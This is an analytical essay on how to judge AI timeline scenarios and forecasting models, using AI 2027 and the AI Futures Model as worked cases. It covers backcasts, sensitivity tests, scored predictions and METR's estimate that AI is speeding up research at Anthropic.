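The best argument for vivid scenarios is that people ignore dangers they have never pictured. High-end climate scenarios are still useful for this reason. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that even with medium emissions, there is about a 2 percent chance of 4°C or more of warming by 2100, because the climate may respond more strongly than expected. An engineer designing a flood barrier might want to know what 4°C of warming would do, even without expecting it to happen.

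The earlier choice between preparing for fast AI progress and waiting shows how the same story can help one person and mislead another. In that example, preparing was worthwhile above a probability of about 16 percent. Suppose the evidence supports 25 percent, but someone who has never imagined fast progress puts it at 5 percent and waits. The expected loss is 5 from waiting and 3.25 from preparing, so a story that made them take the possibility seriously enough to prepare would reduce their expected loss by 1.75. Now suppose the evidence supports only 10 percent, and the story raises someone's estimate to 25 percent. They prepare, with an expected loss of 3.1, when waiting would have meant a loss of 2. The story leads both people to prepare, and whether that helps depends on how far their estimates were from the evidence beforehand.

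Scenarios can also influence the events they describe. AI 2040's consultant worried that stories about a race between the United States and China make racing seem normal and restraint seem naive, which could encourage the race. This effect is plausible but hard to test.

A scenario can also reduce trust in its authors. AI 2027's critic feared that if 2028 arrives without a catastrophe, people will treat warnings about AI like the predictions that the world would end in 2012. One of the scenario's authors called this "a very reasonable concern" and said the team should probably have made its uncertainty clearer or set the story later. President Trump attacked RCP8.5 despite years of careful statements about what the pathway was for, which suggests that the concern is realistic.

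Several contrasting scenarios are safer than one, though Tetlock's experts show that people may come to believe each of them a little too much. Readers can notice this error if they add up the scenarios' probabilities and get more than 100 percent, a check they can't make with only one scenario.

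## How can a reader tell whether a model predicts or only checks?

Model builders rarely publish the order in which they worked, so a reader can't tell from the equations whether they derived the date from the model or built the model to fit a date they already had. Six tests can help, though each can mislead. They show whether the builders tried to make a prediction, which can still be wrong. The AI Futures Model is a good test case because the group behind AI 2027 released it in December 2025 and has publicly revised the resulting forecasts several times since.

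### The AI Futures Model

The model simulates research at a leading AI company as a loop. People and AI systems do the research, using computing power for experiments. Their discoveries make AI software more efficient. More efficient software and more computing power both raise effective compute, which makes AI better at research.

The simulation has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until it reaches the automated coder milestone. To estimate how much effective compute this requires, the December version extended METR's trend to a time horizon the forecasters judged long enough. In the second stage, AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it is a superhuman AI researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers. Progress then speeds up or slows down, depending largely on whether AI's taste improves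 faster than good ideas become harder to find. The builders said they had data to support only some of the inputs and guessed the rest.

With Lifland's central inputs, the model put the superhuman coder in December 2031. That is about five years later than the AI 2027 time-horizon model's date if growth was superexponential (January 2027), and about three years later than its date if every doubling took equally long (September 2028). The builders broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

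| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years later |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | 1 year later |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year later |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year later |

They attributed the shift mainly to better modelling, and the breakdown supports this. Only about 0.6 years came from time horizons growing more slowly than they had expected. Much of the change in the first row came from correcting the old equations, which had a bug and left out diminishing returns to research. If correcting the equations moves the date this far, the data only weakly supported the original date.

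In December, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was 2030 and Lifland's was mid-2032. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues had moved these medians earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because new AI models had kept to the faster time-horizon trend and were impressive at coding. The dates moved slightly earlier again in August.

The latest revision, from November, is much larger. Lifland and colleagues now expect the superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone than the automated coder, during 2027. Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which they inferred that AI progress at Anthropic had been about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate.

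### Did the builders fix the inputs before they saw the answer?

Forecasters who set every input before running a model can't have chosen the inputs to produce its answer. Few disclose as much about how they chose inputs as Lifland and colleagues did in August, when they added coding uplift and revenue as ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. They wrote that they had done their best not to look at results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged that they might still have been biased towards their existing views. They also disclosed that Lifland had seen the results of a simplified model before setting some of his inputs.

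The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo had guessed his inputs without working out what they implied, so he took the agreement as a reason for slightly more confidence. That is fair, but the methods are only partly independent, because he guessed the inputs for all three and each supplies one number to the same larger model. A mistake in the rest of that model would move all three dates together.

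This test can mislead because people who have worked with a model for months can predict what an input will do without running it. In April, Kokotajlo cut the necessary time horizon from three years to one, and anyone familiar with the model would have known that this would make the forecast date earlier. He had a reason for the change, but no measurement to support choosing one year over two. An input chosen honestly can also be wrong, as Cotra's 2020 estimate of algorithmic progress was.

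### What result would have changed their minds?

If no plausible result could have changed the author's mind, the model was at most a way of explaining a belief. Kokotajlo has said that the AI 2027 team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible, but few results would have had that effect.

The AI Futures Model had more influence on its builders. In December it gave later dates than Kokotajlo's intuition did, and he mostly followed the model. He also listed evidence that would change his dates. For example, he would expect powerful AI sooner if AI companies' revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and later if it at most doubled. By April, Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold a year and time horizons were growing quickly, so he moved his dates earlier, as he had said he would.

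Authors can also overrule a model after running it. In December, Lifland moved the forecast for the automated coder from the model's date of late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model, replacing its December 2028 date for the superhuman coder with his own median of 2030, and in August he still thought 2030 looked better. By November he expected an even more capable AI in 2027. If that is right, the model's date was closer than his, a comparison readers can make only because he published both.

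When a reader asked whether another year of data should reduce the forecasters' uncertainty, the AI Futures Project replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up". Evidence for later dates might increase uncertainty, though, by spreading the probability over more years. Expecting uncertainty to fall on average is sensible, but forecasters can readily revise a date without ever questioning an assumption behind every version of the forecast. One such assumption here is that AI able to automate AI research will soon be able to do almost everything else.

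### Does the answer respond to a large change in an input?

A forecast should change if something it supposedly depends on changes enormously. The AI 2027 model partly failed this test when its most likely date stayed in 2026 even with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds.

The simplified uplift model from August is easy to test by hand. It assumes that the part of coding uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

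months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's central guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a necessary uplift of 20. These give 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table changes one guess at a time.

| Input changed | Months to automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound | 44 |
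| Present uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, adjusted from the staff surveys | 15 |
| Necessary uplift of 32, the full model's median | 25 |

The model passes, since weaker AI today means a later date. But the table also shows that the date depends heavily on present uplift, which nobody had measured well. The figure of 1.04 came from the low end of a METR study that probably underestimated uplift, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The staff's figure may well be too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

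The full model's output also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the time-horizon trend. In December, replacing superexponential growth with steady doubling moved Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder from 2029 to 2034. Also setting the doubling time to 4 months brought the date back to 2030.

A strong response to a changed input isn't always a good sign. In Davidson's takeoff model, making the hardest tasks harder made the first stages of automation happen earlier, a questionable direction for the change. A user can also get almost any date they want from a model that responds strongly to many uncertain inputs.

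### Does the model reproduce the known past?

A backcast can reveal a mistake years before the forecast comes due. The AI 2027 model is a good example, because it needed a figure for how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress at each point on the way to the superhuman coder. With Lifland's central inputs, the figure started at 1.1 in early 2025 and ended at 8.5. The program filled in the values between them like this:

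speed-up = 1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)^f

Here f is the fraction of the distance to the superhuman coder that AI has covered. The speed-up is 1.1 at the start, when f is 0, and 3.06 halfway, when f is 0.5.

Negative values of f represent times in the past. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the speed-up should approach 1 as AI gets weaker. Instead, it reaches 1 when f is about −0.05 and keeps falling. At f = −0.25 it is 0.66, as if the weaker AI of the time had slowed research down by a third. That is 0.6 times the starting value, which is about the ratio of the 2022 pace of progress to the 2024 pace in titotal's backcast. Jurkovic's estimate that AI tools had added 3 to 30 percent would put the ratio between about 0.77 and 0.97.

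Lifland had intended a different equation, in which only the part of the speed-up above 1 grows:

speed-up = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 ÷ 0.1)^f

This gives 1.87 halfway and 1.03 at f = −0.25. The starting value is about 6 percent higher than that, which fits Jurkovic's range.

The failed backcast exposed a real mistake, but the corrected equation's success is much less informative. Its speed-up is 1.1 at the start and never falls below 1, so it can't imply that AI had added more than 10 percent to the speed of research since any earlier date. It would also pass if the superhuman coder made research 85 times as fast instead of 8.5. The backcast therefore offers almost no support for the 8.5 figure, which matters most to the forecast.

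People may also be wrong about the past. The AI Futures Project later concluded that it had overestimated how much AI helped in early 2025, because it had made its estimate before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

The AI Futures Model did badly when its builders compared it with the recent past in November. Even in Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive from August, fewer than 4 percent of the model's runs had AI speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, much as in history matching, and got a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. The median was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which they thought fitted the evidence.

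Filtering is a reasonable way to update a model quickly, but the new forecast depends on runs that were unusual before filtering. In a typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Researchers could test that directly, and if it is false, the February date loses much of its support.

### Could a rival get the opposite answer?

If two people can defend different inputs equally well and reach opposite forecasts, the model shows what they disagree about but not who is right. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and data, but their forecasts were about two years apart in both December and April. One of them explained on the AI Futures Project's blog that the biggest cause, apart from the model's explicit inputs, was probably "a pure vibes-level difference" about how soon progress in coding agents would lead to full automation. In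 August a reader pointed out that their forecasts were not getting closer, and the reply conceded that this was "somewhat concerning".

The people who worked on the AI 2027 timelines disagreed more. FutureSearch (2025) expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

Another forecast also starts from the same METR report as the November forecast but disagrees with it. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks this is unlikely, though he had earlier endorsed METR's findings. METR looked only at progress in AI research. Extending that progress to expert ability in every field may require data from those fields, which could be slow to collect. Tadepalli also suspects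 that more computing power for experiments caused part of the acceleration, since METR had ruled out only faster growth in the computing power used for training.

Both sides can cite measurements of how fast AI research is going, but nobody has measured how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would master other fields. Tadepalli's assumptions about that later step seem as defensible as the model's, so a reader should treat that part of the forecast as exploration rather than prediction.

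Someone will nearly always disagree with a forecast, so this test can make a good one look weak unless the rival's inputs have comparable evidence. In early 2025, a forecaster could make a good case for a late date by assuming that time horizons would keep doubling every 7 months, but by late 2026 most measurements were against that assumption.

### Did the model make dated predictions that someone scored?

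Dated predictions are the hardest to adjust after the fact. AI 2027 contained many, and its authors scored the first year's in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The results varied a lot between subjects:

| Subject | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, from a start of 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
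| Leading AI company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, had been more favourable. It found the world only about a month behind the story at the end of September 2025, but noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

The 65 percent is an average over categories, which the authors chose because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75 percent, and the median was 84 percent. By August their estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent, partly because they had dropped some old predictions. They also considered leaving out public awareness of AI, their biggest error, since it has little to do with how fast AI improves.

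Sometimes it wasn't clear what the prediction had been. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reached the superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the website, which had an error in it. The first figure is a fair test of the model, but the second is the right score for the curve that readers had seen in April 2025.

The authors use the score to adjust their dates. In their story, the automated coder arrives at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75 percent of the story's pace it would take 28 months, until about the middle of 2027, and at 60 percent it would take 35, until early 2028. This adjustment assumes that later events will slip by the same proportion as the early ones. That assumption is convenient, but there is little evidence for it.

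A forecast is fairer to score when it includes a range. For the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. If the work week that METR reportedly measured in November was a 50 percent horizon, the result is above her median and near the top of her range, but her forecast gave about a one in five chance of a result at least that high.

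A good score may also reflect the period as much as the forecaster. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found nearly all of them too slow, with AI company leaders only slightly too optimistic. Someone who always expects rapid progress would have done well over those months without any insight. The score also depends on which measure is chosen. Participants in the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score for the end of 2025, expecting 88 percent when the actual figure was 81, but underestimated AI companies' total revenue by about half.

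### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Research speed-up is the most important quantity to score the AI Futures Model on, because nearly everything later in the simulation depends on it. In February it looked like a failure for AI 2027, because the AI 2027 team judged that the actual speed-up was behind the story. By November the team thought it was five months ahead of it.

The change came mostly from METR's study of Anthropic. Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed internal performance data, computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which is the figure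 in the November forecast.

The estimate of twofold acceleration is itself uncertain. Keeping the 80 percent fixed, METR's other figures imply:

| METR's figure | Total acceleration | Part due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Main estimate | 2 | 1.7 |
| Highest, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks | 2.9 | 2.3 |

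Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Still, Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly double the fastest pace before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

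Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) describes contrary evidence from Google DeepMind, which reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen steadily. The company attributed an unusually strong new model to more computing power and investment.

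Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different account in an interview published by The News International on 29 November. He said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements may be compatible, since AI could contribute a lot while the overall pace stays steady, for instance because other kinds of progress have become harder. The situation may also have changed between the October report and the interview. But the report deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it gave measurements rather than a general judgement.

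Naam also found reason for caution in the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI. From June to October, that length grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would suggest.

The evidence for a large speed-up therefore comes mainly from one company. It matters for a model of the leading company, but it is a narrow basis for moving a forecast by more than a year. If METR's figure of 1.4 is closer to the truth than its figure of 2, AI's part is about 1.3, and there is much less reason to filter the model so severely.

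If METR's main estimate is right, though, the repairs of December 2025 made the forecast worse in one respect. AI 2027 predicted that software research would go 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The new model greatly reduced AI's early effect on research, and this change accounted for about two of the five years it added to the forecast for the superhuman coder. There were good reasons for the change, but the old model may have been closer on this point because its errors happened to offset something it left out. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in November and reached no firm conclusion.

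By these tests, the AI Futures Model is mostly predictive up to the superhuman AI researcher milestone. Its builders tried to set inputs before seeing results, changed their minds because of the model, and gave a probability for something that METR later estimated. The model did poorly on that estimate, which was possible only because it had made a real prediction.

### What should authors state?

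Readers could avoid most of the guesswork in these tests if authors described how they used the model. Authors could list which inputs are measurements and which are judgements, and say whether they made each judgement before or after seeing the results. They could also give the model's date beside their final one and explain any difference, as Lifland does.

Authors should also state the conditions under which their forecast applies. Until August 2026, readers of the AI Futures Model could not know whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. The supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of the forecasters assumed they did not. The group now says its dates are for development that goes as fast as technically feasible. Someone who expects a long pause should therefore use later dates, even if they accept everything else in the model.

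Near-term predictions let readers judge a forecast before its final date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better if the company had defined the prediction more precisely and said what should happen along the way.

A note like this can be short. AI 2027 could have explained in a sentence or two beside the story that the team chose the date first and used the published timelines model mainly to check it.
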